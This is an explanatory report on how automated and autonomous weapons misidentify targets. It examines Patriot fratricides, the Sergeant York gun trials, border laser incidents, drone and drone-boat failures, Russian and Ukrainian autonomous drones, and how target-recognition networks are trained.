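According to Hawley's 2017 account, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The director either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The missile flew to where the false track had led it, switched on its seeker, found the F/A-18 there and killed White.

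If Hawley is right, three of the failure types occurred in one accident: the software classified interference as a missile, nobody intended the launch, and the seeker locked on to an aircraft that the system had never selected. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report that gives a different account, in which Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved without independently examining the information. Hawley's account suggests that a confusing set of modes was at fault, while the other suggests that the operator's failure to check was. The firing records should show which happened, because an approved shot and an automatic one begin with different commands.

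The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had followed their training. In a third incident, a US fighter attacked a Patriot radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first.

### What the tests had already shown

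American units carried out 11 Patriot engagements in the invasion, and two of them, or 18%, brought down friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, compares nine engagements of enemy missiles with some 41,000 coalition sorties. The two shootdowns amount to one in about 20,000 of those flights. The panel points out that with around 60 batteries monitoring the same sky, the system had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. This is the same problem as with the two tanks among 500 look-alikes, since there were over 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

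At that rate, a trial with a few hundred friendly flights would probably end without a shootdown. Yet the weaknesses behind the accidents had already appeared in exercises and tests. The panel said that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the will and money to fix it. Hawley reported in 2007 that Patriot had misclassified objects in a series of operational tests. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crews' training and procedures did not include the information. The testers assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested whether they could.

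The tests themselves also had gaps. The Pentagon's test office, in its 2004 report *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, notes that Patriot's initial operational test had only one flight simulator. The test could therefore cover only one battery at a time and could not reproduce several batteries passing tracks to one another. The office wanted further tests during large exercises, with many types of aircraft and sensors. The RAF board found that ground crews checked only Mode 4 before take-off, and the head of RAF Strike Command called for an identification check with every aircraft once it was airborne.

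Hawley says the prime contractor, the Army's development offices, its test organisations and his own profession were among those who overlooked or played down warnings about the human problems. These groups often treated the problems as training issues to fix later, and mostly did not fix them. After the war, the Army tested software meant to correct the faults, but mistaken shootdowns and the conditions that led to them were still frequent. The request to release that software to units largely left out these findings. A developer could therefore meet the Army's formal requirements while a known cause of wrong engagements remained.

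### Operators who trusted the machine

Both boards of inquiry criticised how the Army had prepared its crews. The RAF board found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. Psychologists call the resulting error automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. A general at the Army's air defence centre told Hawley's laboratory that the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

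Hawley had warned of this in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the manual describes it as under human control. He bases this on interviews and inquiry documents, which cannot prove that a more sceptical crew would have held its fire. But the RAF board found that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, which lends his view considerable support.

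The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, and the Army changed its training and procedures. According to Brookings, crews may now engage aircraft only in manual mode, but they still typically use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. The manual-mode rule protects aircraft that Patriot recognises as aircraft, but it would not by itself have protected the Tornado or the F/A-18, because Patriot had classified both as missiles. Protecting them would have required better classification or an operator who questioned it.

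Giving people more control does not remove the problem either. In 1988 an American cruiser's crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, for a fighter and shot it down. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the strike group had treated one of the contacts as an incoming cruise missile. According to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, the Navy's investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Operators who check the machine still need working equipment and accurate information about what is in the air.

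### The lasers near El Paso

In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection fired a high-energy military laser near Fort Bliss, an Army base by El Paso, Texas. The Pentagon had given permission, but nobody had coordinated the firing with the Federal Aviation Administration, which controls civilian air traffic. Michigan Public's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) reports that an unnamed US official told NPR the officers had shot down a suspected drug cartel drone, which now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon. But Michigan Public's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), an Associated Press report from two weeks later, says the laser did not hit a target.

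The officers may have fired at a balloon, but they cannot have both shot it down and missed it. The government publicly gave a different explanation. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed the airspace closure on a cartel drone and announced that the threat was over. The local congresswoman, Veronica Escobar, said this was not what Congress had heard. Debris or a recording from the laser's sights could settle the matter.

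The effects on air traffic are better established. Late on February 10, the aviation agency closed the airspace around El Paso for a planned ten days, but reopened it within hours. Airlines cancelled flights, and medical evacuation aircraft had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away.

On February 26, members of Congress said that the military had used a laser to shoot down a Customs and Border Protection drone. The agencies involved confirmed in a joint statement that the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, but did not say whose it was. The aviation agency closed more airspace around Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso, without affecting commercial flights.

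In these accounts, people decided to fire, so the cases do not show an autonomous weapon choosing the wrong target. It is unclear how much the laser's software contributed. If a computer labelled the balloon as a drone and the officers accepted the label, the first case would resemble the Tornado case. If they judged it by eye, it would be an ordinary human mistake. Even perfect target recognition of the usual kind would not have prevented the second incident, because the object really was a drone and the soldiers needed to know who owned it. A shared list of government flights, or a call to the border agency, could have told them. A fully autonomous laser would need the same information and would have no person to get it from if the link failed.

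The Pentagon and the aviation agency planned joint laser tests for March 7 and 8 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* (Ding, 2026) quotes the military as saying that the tests would address the agency's safety concerns. Such tests can help establish how far a beam endangers other aircraft. They would not show whether a crew can tell a balloon from a drone unless the testers also put up balloons and friendly drones without telling the crew which was which.

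The military kept using the weapon. In September 2026 officials said that it had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks, while the number of drones probing the border fell by 75%, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. The laser may have caused the drop, but the period is too short to rule out other causes. Judging how well the crews identified their targets would also require knowing how many balloons, birds and friendly drones they fired at or nearly fired at.

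## Trial records: what weapons did in development tests

Unlike an accident investigation, a full test record covers successful attempts as well as failed ones. Outsiders seldom see one, but congressional auditors published much of the record for the Sergeant York, an American anti-aircraft gun of the 1980s now best known for a story that it targeted a latrine fan.

### The Sergeant York gun

Ford Aerospace built the Sergeant York gun, also called DIVAD (for "division air defense"), to travel with the US Army's tanks and protect them from helicopters and low-flying jets. Radar found the targets and a computer aimed the twin 40 mm barrels. According to Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984), the crew had little to do except switch the gun on and pull the trigger when the computer signaled them to. The GAO audit report *Sergeant York* (1986) says the Army planned to buy 614 guns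 for $4.04 billion.

The Army wanted the gun quickly, so it had Ford assemble it from proven parts, including a fighter aircraft's radar, and postponed much of the testing until production had begun. Ford had won a competition in 1980 even though, by Washington Monthly's count, its prototype hit nine targets and General Dynamics' hit 19. The target drones had flown in straight lines. Under Ford's contract, the Army could buy three batches of guns at fixed prices. It had to decide on each batch by a set date, however the gun had performed by then, and GAO thought officials gave the favourable prices too much weight.

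In February 1982 the Army showed the gun to officers and members of Congress at Fort Bliss, Texas. When the crew switched on the computer, the barrels reportedly swung towards the reviewing stand, and several guests were slightly injured jumping for cover. A Ford manager said that washing the vehicle for the occasion had fouled the electronics. If he was right, the crew had lost control of the aim, and nothing suggests that the computer mistook the guests for a helicopter. The Army approved production three months later.

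Congress did not always get the full results. Connor (1984), a GAO official, told the Senate about a durability test in which the gun was supposed to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles. It fired about 3,600 rounds and broke down so often that it covered less than 300 miles. In its summary for Congress, the Army said only that there had been fewer events than planned.

### The latrine fan

In November 1984, Washington Monthly reported that one of the guns had locked on to a latrine fan during a test. The magazine credits the story to Michael Duffy of the trade paper Defense Week. It adds that Ford officials called Duffy and asked him to write "building fan" or "exhaust fan" instead.

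That call is the best evidence for the story, because Ford apparently disputed only what kind of fan it was. But the magazine gives no date, place or test report, and it repeated another reporter's work in an article that attacked the whole programme.

The story is physically plausible. The gun's radar filtered out trees and buildings using the Doppler effect, the change in frequency when an echo comes back from something moving. But the blade tips of a 30-centimetre fan turning 25 times a second move at π × 0.3 × 25 ≈ 24 metres per second, or about 85 km/h. Seen edge-on, they could return an echo with the same frequency shift as one from a slow helicopter.

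Official records show that the gun had trouble of this general kind. Ford's own assessment in 1984 listed target classification by the search radar among the requirements not yet met, and Connor also mentions a design problem with "track radar locking". In the final round of tests, the gun failed two specifications for correctly identifying certain "incoming objects". The details are classified. None of this confirms the story about the latrine fan, since a fan is not an incoming object.

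Something like this probably happened. It would count as a wrong lock-on, and also as a wrong classification if the computer labelled the fan as an aircraft. Washington Monthly does not say the gun fired.

### Several verdicts on the same trials

In June 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told the Army to show why he should not cancel the gun. The Army responded with a five-day test at Fort Bliss. According to Washington Monthly, the radar could not find the target, a helicopter drone, until technicians fitted the drone with four lenses that strengthen radar reflections. The Army said the lenses made up for the drone being smaller than a Russian attack helicopter. A Pentagon radar expert told the magazine that they did far more than that.

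The size of the correction matters because a radar's detection range grows only with the fourth root of the target's reflecting area. The radar could detect a helicopter that reflected twice as strongly as the drone from only 19% farther away. If the lenses made the drone reflect 16 times as strongly, the radar could detect it from twice as far away.

The magazine also says there were no jammers and no other aircraft that the gun might have aimed at instead. This may be true only of the live firing. Connor reports that the crews tracked and engaged several air targets, with and without jamming, but lists successful firing only in a "benign environment". GAO judged the test inconclusive because the conditions were unrealistic and the numbers too small.

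The decisive tests came in 1985. In the developmental test, the gun met 141 of the 163 contract specifications the Army checked. In the operational test, crews fought 30-minute mock battles, 51 of which counted. The Army would consider the gun effective if friendly forces lost 27 to 36% less to air attack than with the Vulcan, the older gun it was meant to replace.

The evaluators then disagreed about the result:

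- The Army centre that ran the experiments worried that 51 battles were too few. It counted more than 1,200 separate opportunities to engage an aircraft and concluded that the gun was ineffective.
- The Army's operational test agency removed the battles in which the aircraft had posed no threat and concluded that the gun met the standard.
- The Army's official evaluation found it significantly better than the Vulcan.
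- The Pentagon's new test office, using the same data, found only a marginal improvement and said that the gun did not adequately protect the troops.

Weinberger accepted the last of these because helicopters could attack from beyond the gun's range and the gun was ready for use at most 64% of the time, against a requirement of 90%. Misidentification was not the main reason.

The same trials produced an unusually detailed record of how the crews used the computer. *Human Factors Performance Data for Future Forward Area Air Defense Systems (FAADS)* (Babbitt, Seven and Muckler, 1989) analysed 271 engagements from 15 mock battles without live ammunition. In each engagement, a crew member made the final decision to fire and pulled the trigger. This selection suits a study of reaction times, but it leaves out engagements that crews broke off, including any in which a gunner held fire after seeing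 that the computer had picked the wrong object.

### Cancellation and the fraud charges

Weinberger cancelled the programme on August 27, 1985. By then the Army had ordered 146 guns, at target prices of about $789 million, and Ford had delivered 64. In February 1984 the Army had told Ford that its performance was "totally unacceptable" and used its contractual powers to suspend production, but it also waived contract requirements so that it could accept the first guns. The Pentagon's inspector general separately accused Ford of overcharging by $84 million.

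The Army also had a warranty that was stronger than usual for the time. It obliged Ford to correct design faults at its own expense, but only where the gun fell short of the contract specifications in a developmental test. The warranty did not cover the operational test, so Ford could have met all 163 specifications without having to fix a gun that failed to protect the tanks.

The criminal case was against General Dynamics, which had lost the competition. In December 1985 prosecutors charged the company and four executives over their work on the rival prototype, The Christian Science Monitor's *General Dynamics under Pentagon's gun again* reported. One of the four, James Beggs, had since become head of NASA. The defendants faced one count of conspiracy to defraud the government and six of making false statements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trial Cleared for 4 in General Dynamics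 Case*.

The indictment alleged that the company hid cost overruns by charging work on the prototype to other government-funded accounts, and recovered about $3.2 million that way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Delays General Dynamics Fraud Trial*. Nobody accused the company of faking a test or hiding a fault in the weapon.

Prosecutors later dropped the charges. *Defense Firms Firing Back at the Pentagon* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reports that the Justice Department admitted it had never understood the contract and had not interviewed the senior Army officials who negotiated it. Beggs had resigned from NASA and spent two years preparing a defence. General Dynamics sued the government for $29 million in legal costs and won more than $25 million, but an appeal court reversed the award.

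### Drones and drone boats in 2025

More than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice autonomy software failed during a US Navy exercise in May 2025. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a hostile blog post based on a Wall Street Journal investigation, says the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when the software rejected commands and left boats idling. Crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning.

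A boat that stops when its software fails is a hazard to nearby vessels, even though stopping may be the safest thing it can do. Four sailors later added warnings to a routine report. Press summaries collected in OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* mention extreme risk and possible loss of life if nobody fixed the problems. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

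In July, two boats collided in a separate test off California involving two other companies, Saronic and BlackSea. One boat had stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, the other hit its side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the crash, also describes an accident a few weeks earlier, in which a BlackSea drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water, but declined medical attention after being rescued.

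A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of human error and software failures. Part of the problem was communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Similarly, the Sergeant York's proven parts did not work well together.

Anduril had other failures that year. During an Army exercise in Germany in January, one of its Ghost reconnaissance drones spun out of control and crashed near soldiers. The company blamed a rotor fault, according to DroneXL (2025). In August, a test of its Anvil, which intercepts other drones, started a fire that burned 22 acres. In November, an Altius dropped from an aircraft over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground, and a second Altius spiralled down in another test soon afterwards. OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*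 cites an Air Force test summary for both crashes.

These incidents were losses of control or mechanical faults. No machine in these accounts selected the wrong target. The collision off California comes closest, because the moving boat may have failed to detect the one in front of it, but it had not chosen that boat as a target.

Anduril replied that these were isolated cases and, according to The Defense Post, argued that failures are part of its testing philosophy. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) makes the second point more bluntly in its headline.

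The argument about testing is reasonable for the Altius crashes at Eglin. A developer that never breaks anything in developmental tests is probably testing too gently, and a crash on a closed range does little damage beyond the drone. The argument is weaker for the Navy exercise and the crash in Germany, where sailors and soldiers were nearby and were not there to test whether the machine would fail. To support its claim that the cases were isolated, Anduril would have to publish the number of flights and voyages as well as the number of failures. Its claims that it fails often on purpose and that its failures are isolated are also hard to reconcile, unless they refer to different stages of development.

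The clearest contractual penalty fell on L3Harris, which provided autonomy software for some of the boats. After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with the company worth nearly $20 million. Reuters also reported that the Navy office in charge of buying drone boats was under review because of a series of setbacks. BlackSea was still producing dozens of boats a month under Navy commitments of at least $160 million, while Saronic had earned at least $20 million from prototype agreements. Taiwan's military was going ahead with its purchase of Anduril's Altius drones despite the crashes, according to a Taiwanese headline in the OECD collection.

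### Demonstrations and tests in 2026

A demonstration shows that a weapon can do something at least once, usually under conditions its developer likes. A test measures how well the weapon does it, against a standard that the testers set beforehand and the weapon may fail to meet. The Army's 1984 exercise at Fort Bliss began as a test but became a demonstration, because the testers kept adding lenses until the gun succeeded.

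To measure misidentification, testers also have to put out decoys, civilian vehicles or friendly forces and count an attack on any of them as a failure.

In 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's centre for new military technology, tested drone guidance systems from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle and lock on to it from at least 500 metres away. The pilot then let go of the controls, and the drone had to hit the vehicle by itself. A company needed two hits in three attempts to pass, but three attempts are too few to judge reliability well.

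Six companies passed the drone tests and one did not. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI* says the six were recommended for procurement. A recommendation improves their chances of selling to the armed forces, but it is not an order.

Neither the ministry nor LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* mentions decoys, civilian vehicles or friendly troops. If there were none, a drone that chased any moving vehicle would have passed as easily as one that could recognise an enemy. This matters because vehicles are hard to tell apart at such a distance. Suppose the drone's camera takes pictures 640 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. At 500 metres, the picture covers a width of about 577 metres, or 0.9 metres per pixel, so a six-metre vehicle seen from the side is only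 about seven pixels long. The software can follow a moving patch of that size, but it has little detail to distinguish an armoured car from a delivery van. A better camera or a narrower view would provide more detail.

The ministry says that a human still decides whether to strike. If the pilot has identified the vehicle before handing over control, the software only has to keep tracking it, and the trial tested that fairly. But one civilian van driving across the drone's path would have made it a much better test, because the seeker could have switched to the van.

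A Swedish trial in January 2026 left more of the decision to the drone, which ranked possible targets, picked one and struck it. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. Such a map can keep a drone out of a village, but it cannot protect a farmer who drives a tractor into the permitted area. The strike showed that the drone could complete the sequence. It would also be evidence that the drone could reject a wrong target if the objects it ranked included decoys, civilian vehicles or friendly troops, but the hit alone does not show whether they did.

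In July the US Air Force and Anduril fired a live missile from the YFQ-44A, an unmanned jet, in California. According to OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch*, the aircraft located and targeted a "digital threat" by itself and then launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, under human supervision. "Digital" presumably means simulated, so the engineers could check, without a real target aircraft, that the software passed a target to the missile and that the missile left the jet cleanly.

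A simulated target is a sensible precaution for a first shot, but it gives the aircraft's sensors no real object to classify. Engineers could add simulated airliners and friendly fighters to see whether the software rejects them, but the OECD summary mentions only the simulated threat. The shot came eight months after the Altius crashes, and the Air Force was still working with Anduril.

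## Battlefield evidence: wreckage, footage and makers' accounts from Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine are both trying out drones that pick their own targets in combat, and neither publishes test reports on them. Outsiders have to work from wreckage, video clips and whatever the manufacturers choose to disclose.

Early claims about such weapons often went further than the evidence. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters the year before. The panel described it as able to attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone. A year later, photographs of a Russian KUB drone in Kyiv prompted "killer robot" stories, partly because its manufacturer had advertised AI target identification. RAS-NSA says that Russian sources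 do not support this, and that a person would have chosen the target before the KUB flew to it. CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* was also sceptical.

### What a wreck can show

A piloted drone needs a way to receive commands, such as a radio antenna, a mobile-phone modem or a spool of optical fibre. If investigators can rule out all of these, nobody was steering at the end, but the drone could still have been flying to fixed coordinates, as cruise missiles have done for decades. A camera and a powerful onboard computer make it more likely that software was choosing the target, although a drone can also use them just to navigate, by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. The best evidence is recognition software that investigators can read, because it shows which kinds of object the developer trained the drone to attack.

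Even if investigators can read a drone's software, it shows only what the drone was capable of doing. They would need the last images from its camera and a record of the object it selected to establish what happened in a particular strike, and an explosion is likely to destroy both. Intact wrecks come from drones that failed to explode, so investigators learn less about the drones that exploded and did more damage.

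### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

Internetua's *«Це поганий знак»* (2026) reported on July 1 that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had described a Molniya drone that attacked a Ukrainian site with only a camera and a computer on board. By July 3, Russia was using the autonomous version on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia, according to DSnews (2026).

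Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times, gives the fullest account of the forensic work. Ukrainian specialists examined the remains of the fatal drone and of other Molniyas that had struck the city. They found cameras and a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars, but no antennas. The fatal drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Its computer had no encryption, so the specialists could open the terrain pictures that kept it on course and the code that defined its targets.

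The operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was supposed to pick the exact point to hit, reportedly the propane tanks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

On this account, the failure was a miss, not a misidentification. Nothing in the published findings suggests that the software mistook the wall, or the people beneath it, for propane tanks. A higher approach or a map with building heights might have saved the three victims, but more accurate target recognition would not have.

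The crash also leaves it unclear how much the software had decided. If the drone's camera could see the tanks, the straight path to them was clear, so the drone must have strayed from it, perhaps because of wind or a slow turn. If the building hid the tanks, the software had not yet found them, and the drone crashed while still following the route its operators had set. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone had selected a target by itself on the final stretch, but cites no image or log showing this.

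Under the Pentagon's definitions, the drone may have been only semi-autonomous, because the operators chose an individual target, the petrol station, and left the software to choose a point on it. It would count as autonomous if it could also attack any propane tank it came across on the way. The code might settle this by showing where and when the search was supposed to begin. Either way, humans decided to attack a petrol station, and a direct hit on the tanks might have killed more people than the crash did.

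All the forensic evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. Ukrainian officials showed the American reporters two other drones, and the wreck of the fatal one does not appear in their article. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, which supports the claims about the hardware but not those about the code. The missing antennas, the silent radios and Beskrestnov's earlier find are strong evidence that these Molniyas flew without pilots, but the claim about propane tanks depends on how Ukrainian specialists interpreted the code.

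*Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) cites several experts who described the system as experimental. Russia began AI-guided test flights of the Molniya in May, two months before the strike, and has not publicly acknowledged the deaths.

Some records of the case are wrong. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the drone selected and struck the petrol station. A researcher counting errors from such entries would list this strike as a hit on the intended target.

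### The V2U

Like the Molniya, the earlier Russian V2U drone has a Jetson Orin, as Hubina reports in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U chooses its own targets. SMG Conferences quotes a more cautious profile on a Ukrainian sanctions website, which describes "automatic targeting possible".

Accounts of the wreckage of Russian V2U drones conflict on whether an operator could control them. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us that found none of the communication parts needed for remote control. The paper concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous drone. But *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* reports that Ukrainian intelligence found a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which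 would let a pilot fly the drone by video.

Both findings can be correct if Russia equipped batches differently, as it might with a design still under trial. In that case, investigators have to check each wreck for a data link before ruling out a pilot. If a V2U with a working modem hit the wrong object, a person could have been controlling it.

Observations of drones in flight also provide some evidence. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes a Russian drone, probably the V2U, that flew in groups of up to six with wings of different colours so that the drones could recognise one another. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in test formations, or 900 to 1,500 in 30 days. If one in a hundred hit the wrong object, there would be 9 to 15 such errors in that time. Ukrainians on the ground could hardly distinguish these from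 other attacks, but the Russian developers could estimate the error rate if they recorded where they had sent each drone and what it hit.

OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) lists attacks on groups of people, including at markets. The location of a hit does not show whether the drone made an error. The software may have mistaken market stalls for military vehicles, but it is also possible that the developer trained it to attack crowds or that the operators sent it to the market, in which case the drone would have done what they intended.

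CSIS also writes that Russia kept refining the V2U despite civilian casualties. Yet Kateryna Bondar, an expert at the centre, called the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if nobody had documented the deaths well enough to attribute them to the software.

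### The Lancet that turned aside

A video from early 2024 comes closer to showing a real misidentification. A Lancet-3, another Russian attack drone, locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned aside at the last moment and struck a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

Lancet videos show the operator's screen. Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* describes one from an attack on a rocket launcher near Toretsk. The operator held the launcher inside a large square until a green border and the words "target acquired" appeared. The crosshair then stayed on the launcher until the strike.

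The display does not show whether the software or the operator was steering. Breaking Defense reports that the journalist David Hambling pointed out that the software might have been guiding the drone or only marking the target for its operator. If the software was guiding the drone into the debris, it had locked on to the wrong target; otherwise, the operator missed. A log of the steering commands would show which happened.

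Hambling also noticed that the "target locked" message had disappeared from the newest videos. He inferred that Russia had released the software too early and withdrawn it, though outsiders cannot confirm this. *The revolution that wasn’t* (Freedberg, 2024) quotes the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which judged that the Lancet-3's autonomy was advertised but unverified.

Later evidence makes software guidance more plausible. CSIS cites a Lancet operator who said he could switch on an AI function that took over in the final approach. But when CSIS asked Ukrainian specialists about footage of a Lancet attacking a Ukrainian drone boat, they thought a person had probably been steering. This was an informed guess based on the shape of the flight path.

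Published footage is also selective, because makers and military units have little reason to post failures. Even apparent successes can mislead. Forbes' *Spiking The Guns* (2024) quotes an officer who had seen the destruction of his own gun online several times while the gun "remained alive and well". Researchers therefore cannot calculate a hit rate from strike videos, let alone a rate of wrong hits. The Lancet clip shows at most that this kind of error happened once.

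### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

Ukraine's best-known test of this kind became public two years after it took place. On June 10, 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported that a Ukrainian team had sent out drones with instructions to destroy anything in a given area. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone company Aero Center.

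Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) puts the number of quadcopters at ten. They flew towards the front near Bakhmut, where they switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode" and searched for targets without a link to a pilot. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that "you cannot see the video, nothing". Internetua reported that piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. Watson (2026) also reports a destroyed lorry.

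Three drones would be enough to account for two soldiers and a lorry. The other seven may have hit the same targets, crashed, run out of power or struck something that nobody found. The piloted drones would have been unlikely to find a wrong target outside the area they searched. A body alone also could not show which weapon had killed the soldier, because artillery and other drones were killing people there too. Pictures of the same ground from just before the attack would have helped.

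A piloted drone watching from above could have recorded what each quadcopter approached. The quadcopters could also have stored their own video, though the explosions would probably have destroyed most of it. Without such records, the team could confirm that some Russian soldiers were dead but could not rule out that the drones had also attacked other people.

The instructions make it hard to define a wrong target. If the operators meant to destroy everything in the area, the drone would have made no technical error by attacking a medic, a farmer or a surrendering soldier there. Only a hit outside the area would clearly have been unintended.

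According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy had a product to promote and spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. But the story was awkward for his government. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially fields no weapons that select and engage targets without a person. Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test. It probably took place, but the claim that the drones caused those deaths depends on his word and on an inspection whose pictures are not public.

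### The front line as a test site

A commander can clear a weapons range and stop a trial, but the people of Zaporizhzhia had no such protection and no say in the matter. The laws of war do not require enemy soldiers to agree to an attack, so consent matters mainly for civilians and the attacker's own troops. A brigade commander can refuse to let an untested drone search for targets near the brigade's trenches, while civilians have to rely on the care of the people who launch it.

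Nobody is in a good position to record the errors either. Calculating an error rate requires both the attacker's knowledge of how many drones it launched and where it sent them, and the defender's access to the wreckage and witnesses. In the Brave1 trial, by contrast, the same officials could count the attempts and inspect the vehicle afterwards.

Each side also has reasons to shape its account. Russia benefits from presenting its drones as immune to jamming, but not from admitting that one of them killed a student. Life.ru, which receives state funding, presented the Molniya without antennas as progress by the defence industry. TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv* reports that, when debris from a reportedly AI-equipped Lancet fell there, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express suggested the flight may have been a demonstration.

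Ukraine has reason to publicise Russian autonomous weapons that contain Western parts, since this supports its case for tighter export controls, but it has less reason to discuss its own. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. There are no reports of deaths from those tests, but Ukrainian investigators cannot inspect the results in occupied territory, and Russia controls what information gets out.

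CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drones with autonomous navigation often need only one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. Commanders notice that improvement immediately, but a wrong hit behind enemy lines may go unnoticed. CSIS describes how Russia lets volunteers and small workshops experiment, then pays to mass-produce whatever works in battle. The Molniya drone came out of this process. If the state counts destroyed targets but not wrong hits, it will tend to choose drones that attack too readily.

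This way of working also makes it hard to hold a developer responsible. The accounts of the Zaporizhzhia strike do not name the company or engineers who wrote the targeting code. The only firm they name is Nvidia, which made the computer that someone else trained to look for propane tanks. Nvidia denies selling the computer modules in Russia and says it cannot track them after sale.

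## Laboratory experiments: why target recognition picks the wrong object

Investigators may learn from a wrecked drone that its software was looking for propane tanks, but not how often it would have picked a garden shed instead. Researchers can measure such errors in a laboratory, where they can choose the training images, change one thing about the test images and count the mistakes.

### From training images to a decision

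Modern target recognition software is usually a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers typically build and use one as follows:

1. They collect images and label each one with the object it contains, such as "tank" or "lorry".
2. They set some of the images aside for testing. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describe the common practice of choosing these at random.
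3. A training program runs the other images through the network and keeps adjusting its numbers so that the correct label gets a higher score. The network comes to respond to features, which are patterns such as an edge, a bright corner or a texture. Nobody selects these features, and anything that helps to separate the labels can become one.
4. Given a new image, the network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100.
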